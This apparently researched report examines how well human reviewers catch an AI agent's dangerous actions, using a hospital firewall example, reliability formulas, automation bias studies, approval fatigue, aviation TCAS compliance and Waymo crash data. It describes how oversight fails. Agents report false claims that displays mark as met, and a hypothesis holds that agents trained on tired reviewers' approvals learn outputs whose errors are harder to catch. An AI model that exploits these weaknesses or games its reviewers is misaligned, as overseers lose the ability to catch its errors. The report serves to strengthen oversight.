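The gap was largest for cancers on images without any marks, perhaps because the absence of marks reassured readers. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, since they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's surprising results. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images, but without them the gap was still 61% versus 73%. Because the researchers deliberately selected so many of the tool's failures, the overall gap is weak evidence about ordinary screening. The readers with the tool also recalled slightly fewer healthy patients, so part of the difference may come from a general reluctance to recall patients.

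For the hospital, a test of engineers working without the highlighting software could therefore underestimate Q. The changes the software misses may be harder than average to spot, and engineers may be less likely to spot them when nothing is highlighted.

### THERP's five levels of dependence

A hospital worried about its engineer's miss rate might ask a second engineer to check the first one's approvals. THERP has formulas for this. Let k be the second person's error probability when working independently. The formulas give the chance that the second person fails if the first has already failed:

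| Dependence | Formula | k = 1% | k = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 30% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 6% | 34% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15% | 40% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50.5% | 65% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Under high dependence, a second checker with a 1% error rate therefore misses about half of what the first one missed. If the first checker's error rate is also 1%, both miss about one dangerous change in 200, compared with one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. Training the second checker would hardly help, because even with an error rate of zero it would still miss half of what the first one missed. The hospital would do better to make the two checks less alike.

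Uncertainty about dependence can also matter more than uncertainty about the error rates. Even if both rates are known to be exactly 1%, the chance that both checkers miss a change ranges from 0.01% if their errors are independent to 1% if they always fail together. If nothing is known about dependence, a safety case can support only the claim that the pair is no worse than its better checker.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five formulas into one:

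chance that the second fails = a + (1 − a)k

The degree of dependence, a, is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. It is the share of the second checker's catches that dependence removes. Under high dependence (a = 50%), a checker who would normally catch 99% of errors catches only 49.5%.

The five values have no documented technical basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park show how to estimate a from counts. If the first task fails w times, and the second also fails in m of those cases, then:

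a = (m − wk) / [w(1 − k)]

Yang and Park tried this on students who operated a simplified reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the dependence a ranged from 20% to 100%. These estimates are very rough because each pair had only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials. Yang and Park also assumed that k was 0.001 instead of measuring it, although the students failed the first actions between 6% and 33% of the time. In one pair, the first action failed four times and the second failed in one of those cases, which gives a dependence of 25%. If the students would have failed the second action a quarter of the time anyway, the estimate would drop to zero.

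Choosing a level therefore takes judgment about why two checks would fail together. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) trace dependence between larger tasks mainly to a shared mistaken picture of the situation. They consider dependence likely if a second checker knows and trusts the first and doesn't have to fill in a form, though new information can break it. They also warn against assuming dependence merely because two human failures appear in the same sequence of events, whereas THERP treats dependence between small steps as the normal case.

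By this reasoning, two engineers who read the agent's summary of a change are likely to fail together if the summary is wrong. They are more likely to catch each other's mistakes if one reads the summary and the other reads the actual commands, though both might still misunderstand the same unusual firewall.

In most cases, a newer method from the NRC replaces the choice of level with a calculation. The analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second task, then recalculates the second error probability under those conditions. In the earlier estimate for the engineer, the chance of misunderstanding a dangerous change rises from about 4% to 47% if the agent's mistake also produces a misleading summary and nobody has told engineers to seek confirmation.

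### The Claude Code experiment

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, people and an automated check judged the same dangerous commands, so the dependence between their judgments can be measured. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the check caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

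| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, or 5.2%. The check alone let through 11.0% of dangerous commands, and the testers alone let through 86.4%. Together, they would let through 10.4%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that human review with an automated check stops far more dangerous commands than human review alone, even though nearly all of the improvement comes from the check. A safety case should therefore report how much each safeguard adds to the others.

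If the failures had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the check's 116 misses instead of 6. A shortfall this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In Yang and Park's terms, a is about 62%, above THERP's "high" level. The estimate is imprecise because the testers made only 6 catches, and their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

This strong dependence makes little practical difference because the testers caught so few commands. Even if the failures had been independent, 9.5% of the dangerous commands would have gone undetected. The testers would have to be far better at catching what the check misses to improve on it by much.

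A reviewer who performs like this could easily do more harm than good. Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 10,000 proposed changes are dangerous and an automated check stops 89 of them. Engineers who performed like the testers would stop roughly one additional dangerous change for every 17,500 proposals. If all harms count equally, they would do more harm than good by spoiling more than about one good change in 17,000.

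The testers' block rate fell from about 17% to 5% as sessions went on, while the check's stayed flat. Because the check was no more likely to fail late in a session, the decline doesn't by itself make the two fail together, but it does mean the testers contribute less. If dependence between the two removed 62% of the testers' catches throughout, the testers would catch about 6% of the check's misses early on and about 2% later.

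These numbers come from a vendor's test of its own product, in which the testers had nothing at stake, and they cover only clearly dangerous commands. Engineers might do relatively better on subtle dangers that depend on knowing their own network, such as a harmless-looking change to the one switch that serves intensive care, but the experiment provides no evidence either way. The testers also judged the commands without knowing the check's result, whereas an engineer who knows that a change has already passed a check might examine it less carefully.

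Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

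This comparison uses real work, but its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose both arrangements cause serious harm in 24 of every 100,000 sessions. If the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automated ones per 100,000, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. No published evidence suggests that flagging differed this much, but it remains possible. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have done different work, and the AI grader may have made mistakes. Because each session used only one arrangement, the comparison can't be used to measure dependence.

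### Scoring the pair instead of the parts

If a person and an AI will work together, it seems sensible to test them together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) proposes this in response to a benchmark whose developers judged AI models unsafe for laboratory use because the models identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that such a model could still be valuable as a second check alongside a researcher. If the researcher spots 80% of hazards and the AI spots 70%, both miss 20% × 30% = 6%. For a tired researcher who spots 50%, the AI cuts the miss rate from 50% to 15%.

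These gains depend on weakly correlated errors, as Radpour acknowledges. The paper expects the correlation to be weak when the AI only advises, because a language model doesn't get tired or grow used to bad practice. The check's steady block rate in Anthropic's experiment supports this as far as fatigue is concerned. But a hazard can also be hard to recognise for someone who is wide awake, and there the two sets of results are less encouraging:

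| | Mammography | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Person misses | 24.7% | 86.4% |
| Machine misses | 25.0% | 11.0% |
| Both miss, if independent | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Both miss, observed | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Share of the person's catches lost to dependence | 43% | 62% |

Multiplying the miss rates is only slightly wrong for Claude Code, where the person adds little anyway, but badly wrong for mammography, where the reader and the tool are both fairly good and a second opinion should be most useful. Even the observed 14.3% was too low a forecast, because readers who could see the tool's marks still missed 24.2%. By multiplication, the tool should have prevented three-quarters of the readers' misses, but it prevented about 2%.

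Radpour's proposal to score the person and the AI together is still a good one. The paper calls for benchmarks that measure correlated errors and whether people act on the AI's advice, but its own figures use neither. If one misses 20% of cases and the other misses 30%, both could miss the same case anywhere from 0% to 20% of the time, depending on how correlated their errors are. A joint score requires testing the person and the AI on the same cases, with the person seeing the AI's output as they would in real work.

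The score must also count good actions that the human and AI together spoil. Radpour treats a false alarm as mere "operational friction", which may be fair when it only prompts a researcher to take another look. But an engineer who responds to a false alarm by editing a correct firewall rule can cause an outage.

An ordinary drill gets this information inefficiently. If the hospital plants 100 dangerous changes and its automated check stops 89, the engineers face only 11 that matter for the joint miss rate. It is better to run about 900 dangerous changes through the check first, which takes no engineer's time, and collect the 100 or so that it misses. The hospital can then plant those among ordinary work over several months, so that dangerous changes don't become suspiciously common. If the engineers miss 70 of the 100, the joint miss rate is about 11% × 70%, or 7.7%. Multiplying the rates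 is correct here because the 70% was measured only on changes that the check missed.

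## How the AI changes its reviewer's performance

The hospital's drill measures the miss rate of engineers who review the current agent. If the vendor supplies a better agent, that miss rate may rise, even with the same engineers doing the same job. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*.

Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator watches it. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think people are unreliable, and leave the operator to take over when the computer fails. But an operator who rarely has to act gets little practice, knows less about the plant's current state, and has little reason to keep watching. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

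Suppose that a new agent cuts the rate of dangerous changes (P) from 1% to 0.1%, while the engineers' miss rate (Q) rises from 20% to 60%. For 10,000 changes:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous changes proposed | 100 | 10 |
| Dangerous changes the engineers stop | 80 | 4 |
| Dangerous changes that get through | 20 | 6 |

The agent proposes a tenth as many dangerous changes, but the number that get past the reviewer falls only from 20 to 6, because the reviewer's miss rate has tripled. A safety case that used the old miss rate would predict 2.

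The system has still improved. But if the engineers also spoil one good change in 1,000, the new total is about 16, compared with 10 for the new agent alone, so their review now does more harm than good.

These figures are invented, but experiments have found miss rates of 50% and more, for several different reasons.

### Declining vigilance

Bainbridge, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, writes that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge therefore considers it impossible for people to monitor for unlikely faults, and would leave that job to automatic alarms. That leaves open who would notice if the alarms failed. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

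An engineer on the loop who watches a list of completed changes for eight hours would spend almost the whole shift beyond that limit. An engineer in the loop at least has to respond to each request, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment also caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. A twenty-minute drill would probably overstate how well either engineer performs over a full shift.

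### Rare dangers

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

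When 10% of the cells were cancerous, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a typical student did alone, because voting reinforces the more common answer, which here was wrong. A hospital with several reviewers should therefore let any one of them block a change, although this would also block more good changes.

The miss rate can rise even if the reviewer is making the best possible decisions. In signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, each change gives the engineer an impression of how dangerous it is. Suppose that these impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and that dangerous changes seem, on average, two standard deviations more dangerous than good ones. The engineer rejects any change above some threshold. If a miss costs 100 times as much as rejecting a good change, the threshold that minimises the total cost produces these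 rates:

| | P = 1% | P = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous changes missed | 16% | 56% |
| Good changes rejected | 16% | 1.6% |

With the better agent, an impression of danger is more likely to be a false alarm, so the engineer needs stronger evidence before rejecting a change. Making dangerous changes easier to recognise would help much more than telling the engineer to try harder, which would achieve little. If the gap between safe and dangerous changes widened from two standard deviations to three, the miss rate at P = 0.1% would fall from 56% to 23%.

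### When checking is worth the time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reaches a similar result by asking how long a sensible person should spend checking an AI's work. In this model, the chance of missing an error after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. An undetected error costs c minutes of later work, and a detected one takes r minutes to fix. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only if it saves more than a minute on average. This gives a threshold for the AI's error rate:

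threshold = κ / (c − r)

When the AI's error rate P is below the threshold, checking isn't worth the reviewer's time. Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ ln(P / threshold), which gives a miss rate Q of threshold / P. The share of work that goes out with an undetected error is P × Q, so it equals the threshold for any P above it.

Suppose the hospital's engineers need 5 minutes on average to find a danger and 10 minutes to fix it, and that an outage loses the hospital 100 hours of work. The threshold is then about 0.083%. With the old agent (P = 1%), engineers should spend about 12 minutes on each change and will miss 8% of the dangerous ones. With the new agent (P = 0.1%), they should spend less than a minute and will miss 83%. In both cases, about 8 dangerous changes in 10,000 get through. The better agent saves a lot of time but doesn't reduce outages. To reduce them, the hospital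 would have to make dangers quicker to find, count each outage as a larger loss, or get an agent with an error rate below the threshold.

The model assumes the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. With the old agent, an engineer who underestimated the rate by a factor of ten would save about 12 minutes of checking and repair per change, but the extra outages would result in a net loss of about 33 minutes. An engineer who overestimated it by a factor of ten would waste only about 7 minutes per change.

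Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, some containing a planted wrong figure, and its instructions stated how often the briefs were wrong. When 30% of briefs were wrong and the instructions gave that rate, no wrong figure got through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help much.

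But the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, instead of gradually checking less as the stated error rate fell. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about overtrust more than it supports the exact formula, and it provides no direct evidence about people.

### Automation bias

The AI's output can also lead a reviewer to think that nothing is wrong. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews research on automation bias for nuclear safety assessors. In one experiment, trainee doctors interpreted heart recordings using a system that researchers had made inaccurate, and their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. In a larger randomised study, accurate AI advice improved clinicians' diagnoses by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice reduced their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the biased AI explained its advice, accuracy was still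 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a significant improvement over biased advice without an explanation.

A study of average accuracy can easily hide this effect, because advice from an AI that is usually right may help on average, while Q describes only the cases in which the AI is wrong. Stein also cites studies in which clinicians answered before seeing the machine's answer. In 6% to 11% of cases, they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. Asking the hospital's engineers to form an opinion first may still be sensible, but it won't fully protect them.

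Asking engineers what they would do is also not enough. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so in a simulator.

Errors in AI-drafted text can be especially easy to miss. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. This figure alone doesn't show how many they would have caught in a colleague's draft.

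### Approval fatigue and speed

People who face many approval requests may stop reading them. Of the 16 agent users studied in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read the requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run a setup script may show nothing of the script's contents. The reports aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a miss rate, but they show that fatigue can lead users to stop reviewing actions altogether.

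*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than increased trust.

A faster agent makes careful review harder, even if each of its changes is no more dangerous than before. An engineer who reviews 200 changes in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If finding a danger takes 5 minutes on average, Lijo's detection formula gives a miss rate of 62%. If the agent proposes 2,000 changes a day, the engineer has about 14 seconds for each and misses 95%. Bainbridge argued that if people have to check a computer's decisions, the computer must make them at a pace and by methods that people can follow, even when this is less efficient.

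### Loss of skill

The evidence for loss of skill is weaker because Bainbridge offers an argument rather than an experiment. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they learn to control a process by practising and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had gained their skills by running them manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. The hospital could have the same problem once it hires engineers who have never configured a firewall without an agent.

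*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper, and some of its support comes from people's own accounts or from studies of quite different tasks, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence doesn't establish that anyone became worse at catching an agent's mistakes. The hospital could test for such a decline directly by repeating its drill every few months with equally difficult changes.

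Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers' fatigue could affect the agents. If tired reviewers approve outputs that sound confident and are easy to skim, and a developer treats approval as a sign of success in training, later agents may learn to produce more outputs like these. Their mistakes would then be harder to catch, even if no more frequent. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

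### How people oversee AI agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, a long record of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the children's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

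The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between types of summary, so the ranking is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

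The third study compared a new display, built around the checklist, with the existing one. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. Judging by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one didn't reduce the miss rate. The small gain came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. One likely reason is that the new display put a green tick beside any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false.

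People may also do less checking at work than in a study. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time. They mostly gave instructions beforehand and reviewed the results afterwards, and some took shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent had followed its plan or treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer still read and approved every line of serious work.

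Interviews can't provide a miss rate, and 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers. Even so, the hospital should check whether its "engineer on the loop" watches the agent as it works or reads a summary afterwards.

Reviewing an agent's work only at the end can be too late. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI annotate 95 failed agent runs. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and in 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the failure. A reviewer shown only the final request may never see that evidence.

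### Remedies

Giving reviewers fewer and more serious decisions doesn't necessarily improve their review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated agent as it took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants reviewed each action individually, while others first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about certain kinds of action.

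The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, so the rules themselves were rarely the direct cause. The two arrangements differed in several ways, so the study doesn't prove that fewer requests made people less careful.

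It may be better to ask people only about the riskiest actions, which would also make a larger share of the requests they see dangerous. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this is the only approach whose proponents claim both low fatigue and high security, but no product had adopted it by May 2026.

Whether screening helps also depends on how many of the dangerous changes it catches. Suppose a screen sends the engineers 500 of 10,000 changes, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. If the engineers miss a quarter of those 80, then 40 dangerous changes get through, 20 that they missed and 20 that the screen did not flag. This is an improvement if the engineers missed 60% of dangerous changes before screening, but not if they missed 30%.

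**Planted test errors.** Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical image-labelling app. A third of the images were tests, after which users learned the right answer. Only 20% of the other images were cancerous. When 20% of the test images were also cancerous, users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. Raising the share among the tests to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

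The hospital would need to plant about 20 dangerous changes a day to copy this, making up 10% of an engineer's 200 daily requests. The students in the earlier experiment still missed half of their targets at that rate. A miss rate measured during the tests would also apply only while the tests continued. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate because operators would then stop trusting it, so the hospital should tell engineers promptly which dangerous changes were tests.

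Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no may help when several people review the same item. When Epping and colleagues combined nine yes-or-no answers per image, the group missed 28% of cancerous cells. When they averaged nine probability estimates and corrected for the users' tendency to guess too low, the group missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Most hospitals couldn't assign nine engineers to each change, but they could use the same correction to decide which changes need a second review.

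**Better displays.** *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four displays on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one display and made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Some unsafe requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew about earlier steps. For example, the agent asked to send an auditor a file into which it had copied confidential data.

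| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is less certain. Compared with the full log, the adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points (95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence display, whereas the checklist in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study raised confidence without reducing misses. These confidence results may differ because the consequence display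 used a separate record of the agent's actions instead of the agent's own account.

The hospital should expect higher miss rates than these, because very few of its changes are dangerous. Even at the same rates, replacing the short description with the consequence display would stop about 31 more of the 100 dangerous changes in every 10,000, but it would also reject nearly 580 more good ones. Reviewing 2,000 changes a day at 33 seconds each would also take more than 18 hours.

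Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and giving them breaks, but they don't report any trials with people who review AI agents. The half-hour limit on vigilance suggests shorter shifts would help. However, Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over a plant to get a feel for what it was doing. If the hospital replaced its engineer every half hour, the new one might never catch up. Rotation is probably more useful for reviewing separate requests than for supervising one long task.

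Bainbridge suggested having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The hospital's engineers could similarly configure some changes without the AI. This should help preserve their skills, but no one has good measurements of how much it would reduce their miss rate when they review an AI agent's work.

The evidence is somewhat better for practice with an AI that fails. Stein reports that exposing pilots to deliberate failures in training reduces but doesn't eliminate automation bias, particularly compared with only warning them that failures can happen. Trainers can only simulate failures that somebody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses.

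## What direct comparisons have found

The hospital would have less to estimate if someone had already compared the results of a similar job done with and without a person. Researchers have made roughly this comparison in aviation, driving, medicine and public services. Many of their reports give only the average result, which shows which arrangement failed less often but not which was more predictable.

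### Pilots and autopilots

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS commands the pilot to climb, descend or level off. Most pilots fly the manoeuvre by hand, but on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly it. The computer chooses the manoeuvre either way, so comparing manual and autopilot responses should show what difference the pilot makes.

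Pilots often respond incorrectly to TCAS commands. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to judge responses to about 1,030 commands by two methods. The stricter method checks whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after 8 seconds, even though an aircraft that is descending fast can't be climbing fast 8 seconds later. By this method, pilots followed 38% of the commands and did the opposite in 34%. The other method allows for a 5-second reaction time and for the limits on how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed. By that method, pilots followed 55% of the commands and did the opposite in 1%.

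The same flights could support a claim that a third of pilots did the opposite of their TCAS instructions, or that almost none did. The hospital could create a similar disagreement if it doesn't specify how soon an engineer must reverse a bad change.

Compliance also varied a lot between types of flight and command. These are the results from the more lenient method:

| Group | Commands | Followed correctly |
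|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 763 | 59% |
| Cargo | 35 | 51% |
| Military and other | 46 | 41% |
| Business aircraft | 185 | 40% |
| "Level off" commands | 759 | 63% |
| "Descend" commands | 122 | 34% |
| "Climb" commands | 148 | 30% |

The study doesn't show how much individual pilots differ. A few may ignore most commands, or most may respond badly now and then. An airline would want to know which, because it can retrain a few pilots much more easily than all of them.

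Not following a command isn't always a mistake, either. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) cites a finding that 51% of commands in the United States came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. American pilots may disregard a command if they can see the other aircraft and are sure they can keep clear of it. The 45% of commands that European pilots didn't follow correctly therefore can't all be counted as mistakes, and an autopilot that obeyed every command would also fly the unnecessary manoeuvres.

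The evidence on autopilots comes from simulations. SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study for Europe's air traffic research programme, modelled a fleet in which autopilots carried out the collision-avoidance commands. Safety improved significantly as long as the autopilot responded within 4 seconds, whatever rate of crew compliance the study assumed.

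*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots complied fully in 68% of experimental runs. Automatic execution raised that share, but compliance fell sharply for "crossing climbs", in which the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. An average over all commands would not show this drop.

A comparison on real flights should be possible. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, about a third of Airbus A330s and A320-family aircraft had the automatic function by September 2021. Michalski and Drozdowski break down their results by aircraft type, but not by whether the autopilot flew the manoeuvre.

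In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, even a perfect autopilot would have left about 2% without automatic avoidance. TCAS was out of service or switched off on 1.4% of the flights, and on another 0.6% it was in a mode that gives warnings but no commands. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of the crews in the second group had selected that mode by mistake.

### How safety studies treat pilots

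Aviation analysts measure the benefit of TCAS with a risk ratio, which is the risk of a collision or near-collision when TCAS is used divided by the risk without it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters between pairs of aircraft and found a risk ratio of 1.59% when both crews respond to TCAS commands.

That figure depends heavily on how the crews respond. If each crew independently fails to respond 10% of the time, which is roughly the share of European commands where the pilot did nothing or did the opposite, then neither crew responds in 1% of encounters, and TCAS gives no protection in those. The risk ratio then rises to at least 2.6%, assuming that one crew responding is no better than two. If each crew fails 45% of the time, it rises to at least 21%. The second figure is too pessimistic, because most of the pilots in that 45% did respond in the right direction,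 but too weakly. Still, plausible assumptions about pilots change the risk ratio far more than the software update the laboratory was testing, which lowered it from 1.61% to 1.59%.

Many safety studies also use the same response probability for every encounter. Londner and Moss analysed 80,955 American encounters and found that the probability depends on the situation, such as whether the command reverses the aircraft's current climb or descent. When they included this variation in simulations of dangerous encounters, the results suggested that standard models may underestimate the risk of collision. The hospital would make the same mistake if it multiplied the average failure rates of its agent and its engineers when both struggle with the same firewalls.

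Homola's thesis on air traffic control, *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels*, compared people resolving conflicts between aircraft by hand, people working with an algorithm, and the algorithm alone. It tested each arrangement at current traffic levels, then at two and three times those levels. The results suggested that automation brought significant safety benefits. A similar test at the hospital could show how many changes a day its engineers can review before their miss rate rises.

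### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driving has much more real-world data, but the data compare a machine with a person instead of a machine with and without a supervisor. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American insurers' highway safety institute, covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. The robotaxis had 64 crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports this as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places.

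With 64 crashes, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 60% to 76% for the reduction. The differences between cities were larger than this range. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where data was relatively scarce.

The comparison required a lot of judgment. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers had to decide which of 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they chose 22% of them. About half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported, so the true reduction could be larger.

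Waymo publishes its own figures, which by March 2026 covered 220.6 million driverless miles. These are its rates of crashes in which anyone was injured, per million miles:

| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | 79% |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 | 86% |
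| **All** | **0.71** | **3.91** | **82%** |

The human injury crash rate in the worst city is 3.6 times the rate in the best, but Waymo's highest rate is only 1.6 times its lowest. The driverless service varied less between cities, whether measured as a difference or a ratio. This also affects how to forecast its safety in a new city. For San Francisco, Waymo's own average of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles would have been almost exactly right, while applying the average 82% reduction to the city's human rate would have predicted 1.3, nearly twice the real figure.

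Some of the variation among human drivers may come from the data. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and uses a national estimate of unreported injuries that may not fit every city. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, while IIHS found a 35% reduction there. The two studies cover different periods and types of crash and use different adjustments to the human figures, so a safety case that quoted only one of them could mislead.

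Waymo's crashes also have fewer people to injure, because nearly half of its miles in California carry no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because airbag-deployment crashes, which depend less on the number of occupants, were also 82% less common.

The latest figures suggest that the benefit has mostly persisted. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo now counts 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles. The March figure was 707, so the estimated reduction was about 2.7 crashes per million miles over the most recent 50 million miles, compared with 3.2 before. A different mix of cities could explain the change.

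None of these figures measure how much human drivers differ from each other. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and Waymo notes that no public data would allow the same comparison with taxi drivers or sober, attentive drivers. The hospital has a similar problem if it compares an agent with its average engineer, since its best engineer might be much safer than both.

### Supervising a self-driving car

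The IIHS study also counted 25 Waymo crashes in which a person was supervising the software, but it had no mileage for those trips, so it couldn't calculate a crash rate. That rate would have given the hospital the most useful comparison, between the same company's software with and without a person supervising.

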